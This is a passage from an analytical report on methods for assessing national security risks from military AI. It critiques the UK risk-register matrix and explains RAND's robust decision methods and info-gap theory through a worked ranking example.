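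Cox proved that a matrix can do worse than chance. The transfusion study adds that negative correlation alone does not make a matrix useless, because its effect also depends on where the actual risks lie relative to the cell boundaries. However, the researchers could find the errors only because they had good records of infections. Nobody has such records for wars started by an AI error, so a defence ministry could not check how wrong its own matrix was.

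### The pandemic and the wrong scenario

The best-known failure of the British system was in its choice of pandemic scenarios, which finer scores would not have fixed. The government had long identified a pandemic as one of the most serious risks facing the country, but every register before 2023 based its pandemic score on an illness like influenza. The 2020 matrix, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, had a separate entry for outbreaks of "high consequence" infectious disease, two impact levels lower, in the band for 41 to 200 deaths. A coronavirus that spread around the world fitted neither entry well.

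City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the public inquiry's finding that another coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and that leaving it out was "a fundamental error". A summary by NHS Providers (2024) lists five flaws the inquiry found, including too much reliance on a single scenario, planners' focus on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread, and too weak a connection between the risk assessment and the plan for dealing with the risk.

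The government argues in the 2025 register that a plan for influenza would still be useful against any new airborne virus, because such a virus would also spread quickly and there would be few easy countermeasures at first. This is true of planning for hospital capacity and staff absences, for example. The argument is a weaker defence of the neglect of prevention, which planners might have noticed if they had considered a wider set of scenarios.

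The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. The UK government says it has reshaped its scenarios accordingly. The 2026 guide rates a pandemic of "disease X", an unknown pathogen, as catastrophic, with a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood. The headline scenario still assumes that up to half the population falls ill, though the guide says the real share could be higher or lower.

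Assigning each risk to a single department also caused problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* points out that the health department was responsible for pandemics but could not decide border policy or economic support. It recommends that the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, lead on emergencies that affect the whole system. The same reasoning applies to a nuclear crisis made worse by AI, which would involve at least the defence, foreign and technology ministries.

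### Preparedness instead of likelihood

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method. The academy consulted more than 130 people and made 13 recommendations. It also proposed a more radical alternative that would replace the likelihood axis with preparedness. Departments would explore several scenarios for each risk, assess the possible harm, and then judge how ready they were to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. High-impact risks with low preparedness would get attention first.

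Assessing gaps in preparation has clear advantages for military AI. Officials may have no idea how likely an AI-driven naval clash is, but they can find out whether the two navies have a working crisis channel. They can also turn a list of gaps into a list of things to buy more easily than they could a list of risks.

Without likelihood, however, officials have no way to choose between two grave risks they are equally unprepared for, even if one is a hundred times as likely as the other. The academy partly agrees, and would still use likelihood for frequent events with good historical data and for risks where the government cannot expand its response quickly. It also warns that a risk might lose funding because the country is already well prepared for it. The government adopted many of the academy's recommendations for the 2021–22 assessment, but the 2025 and 2026 registers still plot likelihood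 against impact.

### What the register is for

David Blagden, an international security scholar at the University of Exeter, drew nine lessons from the British approach in *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018). As the title suggests, he doubts such assessments can do all that governments expect of them.

It is reasonable to doubt the likelihood scores for threats from other states. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of measurements, but their estimate of the chance of an attack depends on how they read a foreign leader's intentions. When both estimates appear as percentages on the same grid, this difference in evidence is easy to miss. To address this, the government gives each score a confidence rating and draws lines around each risk's position to show the uncertainty. Since 2025 it has also reassessed risks as evidence changes instead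 of waiting for a fixed cycle. These are improvements, but ministers cannot learn from an uncertainty line how to compare a well-measured risk with a guess.

The best defence of the register is that its main purpose is to help people prepare. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes it as a planning tool that is not meant to predict events. Different emergencies have many of the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams that would be useful whatever the cause. A planner deciding how many generators a hospital needs can work with a rough idea of the worst plausible power cut, so the 25-fold range within a cell matters much less for this than for dividing up a budget. Like the robustness-based methods, the register favours capabilities that help in many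 different futures.

The defence is weaker when officials use the matrix to set priorities. The 2019 guidance called the assessment a "strategic planning and prioritisation tool". It sorted the grid into red, amber, yellow and green, and red risks were the ones likely to get their own plans. Planning for common consequences also favours response over prevention. An incident channel might prevent an AI-driven clash at sea, while hospital beds and generators would only help afterwards.

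The scoring is also limited for strategic risks because it focuses on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Nuclear miscalculation between other states scores 4 for impact in both the 2025 and 2026 matrices, one step below a pandemic. A government that also cared about deaths in the countries at war would surely give it a 5.

### Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk

AI has no entry of its own among the register's scored risks. The register covers *acute* risks, which are separate events that may need an emergency response. The government classifies AI, like climate change, as a *chronic* risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way of life. Under the 2019 method, departments scored chronic risks in the same assessment, describing each as an increase or decrease over a set period. The government removed them from the 2022 assessment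 and the 2023 register.

The 2025 register lists AI among chronic risks but gives it no score. It notes that AI affects both chronic and acute risks, giving misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It calls the usual assessment by probability "less effective" for them and uses workshops and future scenarios instead. Its section on AI is mostly about civilian matters such as jobs, fraud and bias. The acute risks it connects to AI are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It mentions military competition as a possible arms race that would make global agreement harder.

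The 2026 guide still classifies AI as a chronic risk. At every update, departments must now show how chronic risks interact with and worsen acute events. The guide gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks and making them easier to launch. The 2026 register adds seven risks, including cyber attacks on data centres, water systems and the police, but none is itself an AI failure.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs a separate AI risk register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, but said that the department's register already includes such scenarios and covers defence and national security as well as the economy and society. He gave no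 likelihoods or impact scores, so readers cannot use his answer to compare these risks with those on the national matrix.

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes some sense, because AI is not an event and a likelihood score for "AI" would mean nothing. Exploring several futures also suits a subject on which nobody has good probabilities. But the government chooses the method based on whether a risk is a separate event, regardless of how good the evidence is. Fraud happens every day and produces plenty of data, but it gets no probability because it is classed as chronic. Nuclear miscalculation is classed as acute, so it gets a probability band even though there are hardly any cases to count.

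As a result, a military AI risk can affect the national ranking only by raising the score of some other risk, and the bands are so wide that even a large effect may not show. Suppose that AI in command systems doubled the chance of nuclear miscalculation from 1.5 to 3 per cent. The expected loss would double, but the likelihood score would stay at 3. Doubling a likelihood within that band changes the score only if the starting figure is at least 2.5 per cent. AI could make ten acute risks somewhat more likely without moving any of them to a new cell, even if together these increases added more expected loss than any single new entry would.

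The published scores do not show whether officials have considered this. The 2025 matrix put the likelihood of nuclear miscalculation in the 5–25 per cent band, and the 2026 matrix lowered it to the 1–5 per cent band. The 2026 guide does not explain the change or say whether AI played a part in it.

Officials could deal with much of the problem by writing specific military AI scenarios, such as a false missile warning that two nuclear powers' systems both accept. Such a warning would be a separate event with an identifiable cause, so departments could assess it like any other acute risk and give a wide range for its likelihood. The government has begun to think about AI in this way outside the register. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report from the Emirates' state news agency, WAM, says the government announced in October 2026 that it was preparing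 for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

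## The case for measures that hold up across many scenarios

Officials could argue for years about how likely a false missile warning is. Supporters of robustness-based methods would rather they spent the time planning the response, because advisers who disagree about the future can often still agree on what to do. Suppose one adviser thinks the main danger from a rival's military AI is a surprise attack, and another thinks it is a war that starts by mistake. Both might support an extra warning sensor that works independently of the others, since it would help to confirm a real attack and to expose a false alarm.

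The researchers who developed these methods call this "agree on decisions". They contrast it with "agree on assumptions", in which analysts first settle how likely each future is and then calculate the best option. They object that people who rely on a forecast tend to become overconfident in it, and that opponents of a policy can block it by attacking the forecast, even if the policy would be sound under most alternative forecasts.

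Such agreement is not always possible. The same two advisers would probably still disagree about a defence system that fires without waiting for human approval, because it would help against a real surprise attack but make a false alarm far more dangerous. A robustness-based analysis could show them which belief divides them, but somebody would still have to decide whether to adopt the system.

### Combat models and the Falklands

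The approach grew out of an argument at RAND. In the early 1980s its researchers were working hard on computer simulations of combat, which they hoped would inform decisions about weapons and strategy, but they disagreed about how far to trust the results. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and within days a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the fleet would take weeks to arrive, so the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying the models were for "insight", not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

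Britain won, but lost a ship to an anti-ship missile that worked better than expected. Supporters of robust methods now think the sceptics should have asked whether the models could help Britain decide which forces to send and how to use them. An analyst who does not know how well an enemy missile works can run the model many times, varying the missile's hit rate from very low to very high, and see which plans for the fleet still succeed.

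In 1993 Steven Bankes, one of the RAND researchers, named the two uses of models. A *consolidative* model combines the known facts into a stand-in for the real world, and people should rely on it only after checking it against reality. An *exploratory* model shows what would follow from many sets of assumptions, without favouring any of them. Exploratory modelling answers only part of the sceptics' complaint. The analyst no longer has to know how good the missile is, but the model still has to be roughly right about what a good missile would do to a fleet.

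### Robust Decision Making step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for using models in this way. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how it could work for national security.

Decision-makers begin by sorting everything that matters into four categories: uncertainties outside their control, levers (the actions they could take), cause-and-effect relationships, and the performance measures they will use to judge the results. For a navy worried about clashes between uncrewed ships, one uncertainty is how a rival's ships react when followed. The levers might include an incident channel and a minimum distance between ships. The relationships cover how a collision could lead to shots, and the performance measures might be the number of clashes and the cost. The sorting depends on who is deciding. A navy may only be able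 to guess whether the rival will answer its calls, which makes the rival's response an uncertainty, but the foreign ministry may have a lever because it could negotiate an agreement that the rival will answer.

People can also disagree about the relationships. In Popper's example, John Bolton and Samantha Power, both former US ambassadors to the United Nations, could study the same evidence and draw different conclusions, partly because they have different beliefs about what causes what. Analysts can include both sets of beliefs as alternative models.

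Next, the analysts run each candidate strategy through a large number of simulated futures. For example, an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, and the tax and subsidies together. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly companies learn about new technology from one another. They used a computer to search for sets of inputs that differed as much as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. This gave them 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Running all four strategies through each future produced 6,444 results to compare.

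Analysts choose these futures to cover the range of possibilities, whatever their likelihood. A strategy that succeeds in 80 per cent of the futures therefore does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of success.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. In this step, called *scenario discovery*, an algorithm searches the results for a short description that fits most of the cases in which a strategy fails and few of those in which it succeeds. In a water-management example from Davis's review of RAND's work, three-quarters of the futures in which the baseline plan did badly fell into two groups. In one, the population grew quickly and people voluntarily saved little water, so the plan could not meet demand. In the other, the population grew slowly and people voluntarily saved plenty of water, so much of the plan's cost was unnecessary. The remaining quarter had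 other causes, which the planners would miss if they prepared only for these two groups.

Planners usually write their scenarios before the analysis begins. In RDM, the groups of failures become the scenarios, so each scenario describes conditions that matter to a particular plan.

The fourth step is to compare the strategies' strengths and weaknesses, usually by their regret. In the climate study, the tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage. The tax and subsidies together did best in most other conditions. The combination was the more robust choice because it lost only by a little when the tax alone did better, while the tax alone lost by a lot when the combination did better.

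Popper shows how analysts could present such a comparison to senior officials. He adapts a chart from a study of Israel's natural gas policy, which plots the average regret of four courses of action against the odds of a stressful scenario. One course does best when that scenario is unlikely, and another when it is likely. A third is rarely the best but comes second at most odds. An analyst looking for the best option under a single forecast would probably discard it, but Popper thinks it could suit leaders who cannot judge the odds.

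The analysis uses probabilities only at this stage, and officials need to judge only whether the stressful scenario's likelihood is above or below the threshold at which the ranking changes. Suppose an independent sensor is the better purchase if the chance of a false-warning crisis in the next decade is above 2 per cent. An adviser who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent can both vote for the sensor. If a third adviser puts it at 1 per cent, the three can focus their discussion on whether the chance is above 2 per cent.

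Finally, the analysts use the results to improve the strategies, often by adding rules for changing course as events unfold, and run the tests again. In the climate study, the tax would return to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed. Robalino and Lempert had drawn their conclusion by examining only six of the 30 uncertainties, so they also had a computer search the others for a future that contradicted it. The computer found none, though the search ran for most of the time they spent writing up the study.

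### Assumption-Based Planning and a machine's warning

Assumption-Based Planning needs no computer. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the institute developed it mainly to help the US Army with medium- and long-term planning. The Army had to revise its plans after the Cold War.

Planners start from a written plan and list the assumptions behind it, including unstated ones. An assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan would fail without it, and *vulnerable* if it could turn out false during the plan's lifetime. Planners focus on assumptions that are both. For each, they look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. They also decide which events would warn them that the assumption is failing.

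Suppose a nuclear power uses AI software to detect missile attacks. Officers check each warning against other evidence before they pass it to the head of government, who may want to order retaliation before the missiles land. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the missiles take 15 minutes to arrive. The software needs two minutes to raise the alarm, officers need three to reach the head of government, and the head of government needs five to decide and give the order. That leaves five minutes for the check. If the rival moves its missiles closer and cuts the flight time to nine minutes, there is no time for the check, because the other steps take ten.

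Having enough time is therefore a load-bearing assumption, and a vulnerable one. The plan has at least two more.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers have time to check a warning | The rival deploys faster or closer missiles | Negotiate limits on where both sides put missiles | Protect the state's own forces so that they could survive a first strike |
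| The other evidence is independent of the software | An upgrade routes both sources through the same program | Require separate data and suppliers | Keep a crisis channel for asking the rival directly |
| Officers are willing to overrule the software | Years of correct warnings teach them to trust it | Put false alarms into exercises | Have a second team judge the raw data without seeing the software's conclusion |

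By contrast, if the price of the software doubled, the plan would cost more but still work, so its success does not depend on the assumption about price.

Protecting the forces is the most valuable entry in the table. A head of government who knows that the state could still retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether the missiles are real, so the plan no longer depends on a five-minute check. But if the protected forces are mobile launchers, this hedge depends on the assumption that they will stay hidden, and AI may make them easier to find. Planners should test their hedges with the same procedure they use for the original plan.

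The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly coupled that people have little time to notice an error before it spreads. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies this to AI agents, which act fast inside systems that are already complicated. A missile-warning system that leaves people a few minutes to find an error fits Perrow's description well.

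The procedure's obvious weakness is that planners may fail to notice an assumption. A team that has never heard about the software upgrade will not list the independence of its evidence as a vulnerable assumption. Popper would have officials compare what several rival plans depend on. This makes hidden assumptions easier to spot, because what one plan takes for granted may be missing from another. The procedure also gives no guidance on how to divide a limited budget among the six actions in the table.

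### RAND's munitions study

In an early briefing for the US Air Force, RAND explored many cases to find a good mix of weapons and concluded that this technique could show how robust the options were. Lempert, Warren and colleagues later applied the full RDM procedure to air-launched munitions in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016). Planners have to decide how many of each type to stock without knowing which wars they will fight, in what order, or how much money they will have.

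The team linked two computer models. A fast "weapons on targets" model allocated the available weapons to the targets in a campaign. It ran inside a scenario generator, which the team used to explore many thousands of possible 20-year series of campaigns. Simulating a whole series matters because a force may start one campaign with the stocks left over from the last one.

Lempert and colleagues first tested a broad range of munitions mixes, then looked for ones that might be more robust and stress-tested them over many futures. They also identified scenarios that exposed the strategies' weaknesses, and examined one strategy, "Big+Deter-Mixed", more closely in a moderate and an extreme scenario.

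They did find a robust strategy. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons that the planners aimed to hold and the rules for replacing weapons used in each campaign. To see why the rules matter, suppose an air force starts with 1,000 bombs and 200 long-range missiles, and uses 600 bombs and 180 missiles in its first campaign. A missile costs 20 times as much as a bomb, and the replacement budget would buy 1,200 bombs. If the air force replaces the bombs first, it can also afford 30 missiles, and enters its next campaign with 1,000 bombs and 50 missiles. If it spends everything on missiles, it has 400 bombs and 80 missiles. The stock with more bombs is better for a long campaign against a weakly defended enemy, and the stock with more missiles is better for a short one against strong air defences.

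A study that compared only the initial stocks would not have shown this. With measures against AI risks, too, how a government replaces a used-up vaccine stockpile, or repairs a crisis channel after a rival has ignored it, may matter as much as the original stockpile or channel.

Lempert and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, and it shows that analysts can learn something by applying RDM to a real defence budget question. The strategy proved robust in simulated futures, but nobody yet knows whether an air force that followed it would do better over 20 real years. Munitions are also fairly easy to model, because engineers can measure what a bomb does to a bunker. It is much harder to model how a machine's warning would affect a frightened head of government.

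In a later review, *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) also found that methods for deep uncertainty can be the most suitable way to guide Air Force investments, and they highlighted RDM. RAND both developed RDM and carried out the review, so an outside assessment would be stronger evidence.

### From a method to a way of planning

Davis wants plans to be flexible enough to take on different missions, adaptive to circumstances that nobody expected, and robust to shocks, which is a broader goal than choosing the right strategy from a list. A navy's crisis team would be flexible if it could also deal with a collision between drones in the air, adaptive if it could change its procedures when a rival began to answer calls with an AI system, and robust if it could keep working after a cyber attack on its main network. "Robust" has a narrower meaning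 here than in "robust strategy", a term RAND's researchers often use to cover all three qualities.

The fall of the Shah of Iran, the break-up of the Soviet Union, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all shocked American planners. Davis argues that although people usually judge each such event unlikely, at least one shock on a long list is very likely to happen. If 20 possible shocks each have an independent 5 per cent chance of happening over a decade, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Planners cannot write a detailed plan for each, so Davis recommends general hedges such as reserve forces and research, which he thinks are worth more than the last improvements to a plan for the expected future.

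Davis also criticises a common way of briefing ministers, in which analysts list their assumptions, wait for the minister to accept them, and then present the results. He thinks this is inadequate even if the minister finds every assumption reasonable, because the analysts should also check that nothing they left out would change the conclusion, and suggest ways to hedge if the assumptions fail.

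Popper's proposal, written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would build such habits into the US national security system. He first lists six obstacles to this. Officials plan short-term actions without thinking enough about what follows, as in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Doubts about intelligence are dropped as reports move up the hierarchy. Agencies keep information and responsibility to themselves. Planning teams read ambiguous evidence as support for the plan they already have. The armed services negotiate over a set of official scenarios for so long that nobody wants to reopen them when conditions change. Offices created to think about the future often open with fanfare and disappear in a later reorganisation.

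Under Popper's design, officials from several agencies would first describe the future they want and the possible routes to it, and compare those routes using Assumption-Based Planning. RDM would then test and improve the options. After adopting a policy, the government would keep gathering evidence and use it in the next round. Intelligence agencies would spend less effort predicting events and more working out which developments could make a policy fail, but Popper insists that they would still not recommend policies.

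All the parts of this design exist, but Popper acknowledges that nobody has combined them in American national security, so the proposal has no track record. The obstacles are also largely incentives and office politics, and an agency that resists awkward questions from its own staff could resist the same questions in an RDM study.

### Two arguments for resilience in the AI race

In 2026, RAND published two papers that reach broadly similar conclusions about competition over advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that states will race towards AGI because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way, whatever course the technology takes. Under their strategy, the United States would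 make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, but would not try to slow AI down. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Jackson argues that a country can gain an advantage by managing AI accidents well. Over time, the advantage depends on net benefit, which is the gains from AI minus the damage it does. Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Country B starts two years later, also gains 100, but loses only 15. A nets 60 a year and B nets 85, so B overtakes A just before the end of the seventh year. If B's precautions delayed it by ten years, it would not catch up until 34 years after A started. The argument therefore depends on how much delay the precautions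 cause as well as how much damage they prevent.

Jackson uses four hypothetical futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. In all four, advanced AI brings large benefits, and only the type and scale of the risks differ. They illustrate how resilience could help, but not whether it would be worth the money if AI's benefits turned out to be small. Frelinger and Mueller compare AGI with the history of nuclear weapons, so their argument is only as strong as the similarity between the two. Both papers make a reasonable case for measures that help in many futures, but neither supports it with a stress test like the one in the munitions study. A ministry could take candidate measures from them and do the testing itself.

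### Cost and missing causes

The most practical objection to RDM is its cost. Many studies run on an ordinary laptop, but building the model they need is often too expensive. The RAND Europe team had one month, which would hardly have been enough time to agree on a model, let alone test strategies with it.

Some versions of this approach need fewer resources. Assumption-Based Planning takes little more than a written plan and people willing to criticise it. Davis says that analysts can usually describe a system with between three and twelve broad variables, and add detail only where a variable proves important. They can also explore the possibilities once and pick a small set of test cases for the whole organisation to use. A study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons needed only three kinds of case, to test the speed of response, the ability to find mobile targets, and the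 ability to destroy buried ones. Where no formal model exists, Popper suggests interviewing experts, writing down what each believes about cause and effect, and testing the options against the different accounts.

For a large decision, such as a new warning system, the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the effort of even a full RDM study. The simpler versions should be enough for a modest decision, such as an incident channel, but simpler models leave out more, which strengthens the other main objection.

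One objection is that a strategy can pass every test and still fail because of something missing from the model. Forecasters' models of Channel Tunnel traffic left out low-cost airlines, so running them more times would not have revealed that competition. The climate study's search for contrary cases had the same limit, since it could find only futures that its model could produce.

Supporters reply, correctly, that anyone who calculates expected loss also needs a model, and often uses just one, whereas an RDM study can include several that contradict one another. But this only shows that robust methods are no worse in this respect. Popper replies more helpfully that officials already argue from models in their heads, and that when they write these down, colleagues can see what is missing. This should catch a cause that one expert knows about and another has overlooked, but not one that nobody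 has thought of, which is a serious limitation with a technology as new as military AI.

For those cases, Davis advises governments to prepare for surprise by keeping general capabilities and organisations that can change quickly. This is good advice, but a government could follow it without running any simulations, and it leaves open how much to spend on reserves for unknown events.

Some omissions are deliberate. Davis reports that clients' representatives sometimes resist analysis that goes beyond the standard cases, and warns analysts not to narrow a study to avoid controversy. A defence ministry might be much more willing to test its plans against failures of a rival's AI than against failures of its own. Running more cases will not help if the people who commission the study have excluded the awkward ones.

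There is also little direct evidence on whether these methods lead to better decisions. Researchers have evaluated parts of RDM in laboratory experiments and in the field, but its developers say they need to do much more of this work.

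## One set of measures ranked by rival rules

The choice between robustness-based methods and ranking by expected loss matters only if they lead to different decisions. An invented example shows how much those decisions can differ.

Suppose a ministry can afford only one of four measures, which all cost the same. Its analysts describe four scenarios for the next ten years:

- Slow adoption: armed forces take up AI gradually, and AI-made disinformation does most of the harm.
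- AI-assisted crisis: false warnings and hasty machine advice push two states towards war.
- Non-state weapon: terrorists use AI to help them make a pathogen.
- Rapid AGI: somebody builds AGI before anyone can reliably control it.

The analysts then estimate how many units of harm would remain in each scenario under each measure.

| Measure | Slow adoption | AI-assisted crisis | Non-state weapon | Rapid AGI |
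|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation defence | 10 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Crisis channels | 25 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Biosecurity screening | 25 | 60 | 30 | 74 |
| General incident response | 22 | 45 | 60 | 78 |

Disinformation defence, crisis channels and biosecurity screening are each the best measure in the scenario they were designed for. Screening is also the best by a small margin in the rapid AGI scenario, because it blocks one way an uncontrolled system could do harm. General incident response, a trained team with reserves for any AI emergency, is neither the best nor the worst in any scenario.

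### Five rules and their choices

The ministry has two advisers, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist gives slow adoption a probability of 70 per cent, an AI-assisted crisis 15 per cent, a non-state weapon 10 per cent and rapid AGI 5 per cent. The pessimist gives the same four scenarios 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. If the ministry trusts neither adviser, it can use a rule that needs no stated probabilities.

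Let L(m, s) be the loss that remains under measure m in scenario s. The rules are:

1. Expected loss: choose the measure with the smallest expected loss on an adviser's probabilities.
2. Equal weights: treat all the scenarios as equally likely, and choose the measure with the smallest average loss.
3. Smallest worst loss: find the largest L(m, s) for each measure, and choose the measure for which it is smallest.
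4. Minimax regret: choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, regret is R(m, s) = L(m, s) − min L(k, s), where k ranges over the available measures.
5. Satisficing: set a limit T on the acceptable loss, and choose the measure with L(m, s) ≤ T in the most scenarios.

The table gives the scores under the first four rules. The lowest figure in each column is in bold and shows which measure the ministry would buy.

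| Measure | Expected loss (optimist) | Expected loss (pessimist) | Average loss, equal weights | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation defence | **28.75** | 40.5 | 61.25 | 95 | 50 |
| Crisis channels | 32.5 | **34.5** | 51.25 | 80 | 50 |
| Biosecurity screening | 33.2 | 40.9 | **47.25** | **74** | 40 |
| General incident response | 32.05 | 38.3 | 51.25 | 78 | **30** |

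Every measure ranks first in at least one column. The two advisers use the same rule but disagree, and a small change in the optimist's probabilities would bring them into agreement. If the optimist moved 7 percentage points of probability from slow adoption to an AI-assisted crisis, making the crisis 22 per cent likely, crisis channels would have the lowest expected loss on the optimist's figures too.

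Equal weights are themselves a judgement about likelihood, since they give rapid AGI a 25 per cent chance, two and a half times the pessimist's figure. The result also depends on how the analysts divide the future into scenarios. If they split the AI-assisted crisis into one at sea and one in the air, with the same losses in each, crisis channels would rank first with an average loss of 45, against 49.8 for biosecurity screening, even though the risks themselves had not changed.

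Choosing the measure with the smallest worst loss depends almost entirely on the rapid AGI scenario, where every measure has its largest loss. (Crisis channels do equally badly against a non-state weapon.) Biosecurity screening ranks first with a loss of 74, followed by incident response with 78. If the analysts had put screening's loss at 79, incident response would have ranked first. Probably no one could estimate the effect of DNA screening on an AGI disaster to within 5 units, so this rule makes the decision depend on the least reliable column of the table.

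Minimax regret comes from Leonard Savage, whose theorem is also the main theoretical support for expected utility. The lowest achievable losses in the four scenarios are 10, 20, 30 and 74. Subtracting these from the losses under incident response gives regrets of 12, 25, 30 and 4. Every other measure has a regret of at least 40 in some scenario. For example, a ministry that bought biosecurity screening and then faced an AI-assisted crisis would suffer 60 units of harm, when crisis channels would have kept it to 20. Incident response wins because its regret never exceeds 30, but adding or removing measures can change the result.

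The ranking under satisficing depends on the loss limit. If the ministry can accept a loss of up to 60, biosecurity screening and incident response succeed in three scenarios, and the other two measures succeed in two. If the limit is 30, crisis channels and biosecurity screening succeed in two scenarios and the others in one, so incident response falls from joint first to joint last. Both advisers would break the tie at 30 in favour of crisis channels, because they think an AI-assisted crisis is more likely than a non-state weapon. At 60 their probabilities can't break the tie, because both leading measures fail only in rapid AGI.

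No measure meets either limit in the rapid AGI scenario, so that scenario has no effect on the choice, and a loss of 95 there counts the same as a loss of 74. This is a serious weakness if the most lives are at stake in the scenarios where every measure fails.

The margins in the table are as useful as the rankings. Incident response ranks first in only one column, but it is within 4 units of the top measure in each of the others. Disinformation defence has the lowest expected loss on the optimist's figures, but its worst loss is 21 units higher than that of biosecurity screening. A minister who could not decide between the rules could reasonably choose incident response, since it gives up little under any of the first four.

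### Allowing for error in an estimate

The expected-loss rule takes an adviser's probabilities as given, and most of the alternatives ignore them. A ministry that has an estimate but doubts it may want something in between. Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed *info-gap* decision theory for this situation. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* traces the theory to work on mechanical reliability, where an engineer wants to know how wrong the data and models could be before a design stops being good enough.

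The analyst starts with a best estimate and a requirement, such as an expected loss of no more than 40. A number called the *horizon of uncertainty* represents how wrong the estimate might be. At zero, the analyst treats the estimate as exact. As the number rises, the analyst allows for a wider range of possibilities, which always includes the narrower ranges. A measure's robustness is the highest horizon at which it meets the requirement for every possibility in the range.

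A simple version works for the ministry's example. Keep a share 1 − a of the optimist's probabilities, and give the remaining share a to whichever scenario is worst for the measure. If EL is the measure's expected loss on the optimist's figures and W is its worst loss, the measure meets the limit as long as

(1 − a) × EL + a × W ≤ limit

and its robustness is the largest a for which this holds:

a = (limit − EL) ÷ (W − EL)

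For disinformation defence and a limit of 35, this is (35 − 28.75) ÷ (95 − 28.75), or 0.094.

| Measure | Limit of 35 | Limit of 40 | Limit of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation defence | **0.094** | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| Crisis channels | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.263 |
| Biosecurity screening | 0.044 | 0.167 | **0.289** |
| General incident response | 0.064 | **0.173** | 0.282 |

These figures are easier to judge as probabilities of rapid AGI. With a limit of 35, disinformation defence still meets the requirement if the chance of rapid AGI is about 14 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent the optimist assumes. With a limit of 45, biosecurity screening meets it if the chance is no higher than about 32 per cent.

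A strict limit favours the measure with the lowest expected loss because it leaves little room for error. The worst loss matters more as the limit loosens and allows larger errors. Incident response is the most robust choice only for limits between about 39.5 and 42.3. At 40, the four measures are so close that the ministry should treat the result as a tie. Crisis channels are never the most robust choice, because incident response has both a lower expected loss on the optimist's figures and a lower worst loss.

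The ministry must therefore be able to defend its limit, as with satisficing, and also its starting estimate. If it starts from the pessimist's probabilities, crisis channels are the most robust choice at all three limits.

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, makes this his main objection in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Ben-Haim offers the method for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich argues that there is no reason to think the truth lies near a guess, so an analyst who checks only nearby values may choose a measure that does badly for almost all others. McPhail, Maier and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison of rules in *Robustness Metrics* (2018) for the same reason.

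The objection is right about wild guesses but weaker when the estimate deserves some trust. Some users of info-gap have added the assumption that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, which would justify starting from the estimate. Sniedovich replies that this assumption is not part of the theory. It is also a judgement about likelihood, and a ministry that adopts the method should be prepared to state it.

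### Info-gap and the defence budget

*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) applied the method to a choice much like the ones that military AI raises. (Uncertainty is "Knightian" when people cannot express it in probabilities.) A country divides its defence spending between high-technology forces, which rely on precision weapons, satellites and computer networks, and large traditional formations with tanks and artillery. Ben-Gad and colleagues assume that, within a fixed budget, spending more on high technology reduces the average damage from an attack but raises the chance of extreme damage, which they define as the loss of more than 60 per cent of national output.

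The government has estimates of the chance of an attack in the next decade and of the damage it would do, and both estimates may be wrong by the same percentage. It also decides how far it will let expected welfare fall below the best level it could achieve if the estimates were right. The table expresses this shortfall as a loss of consumption.

| Largest acceptable loss | High technology, % of output | Traditional forces, % of output | Error the plan can tolerate |
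|---|---|---|---|
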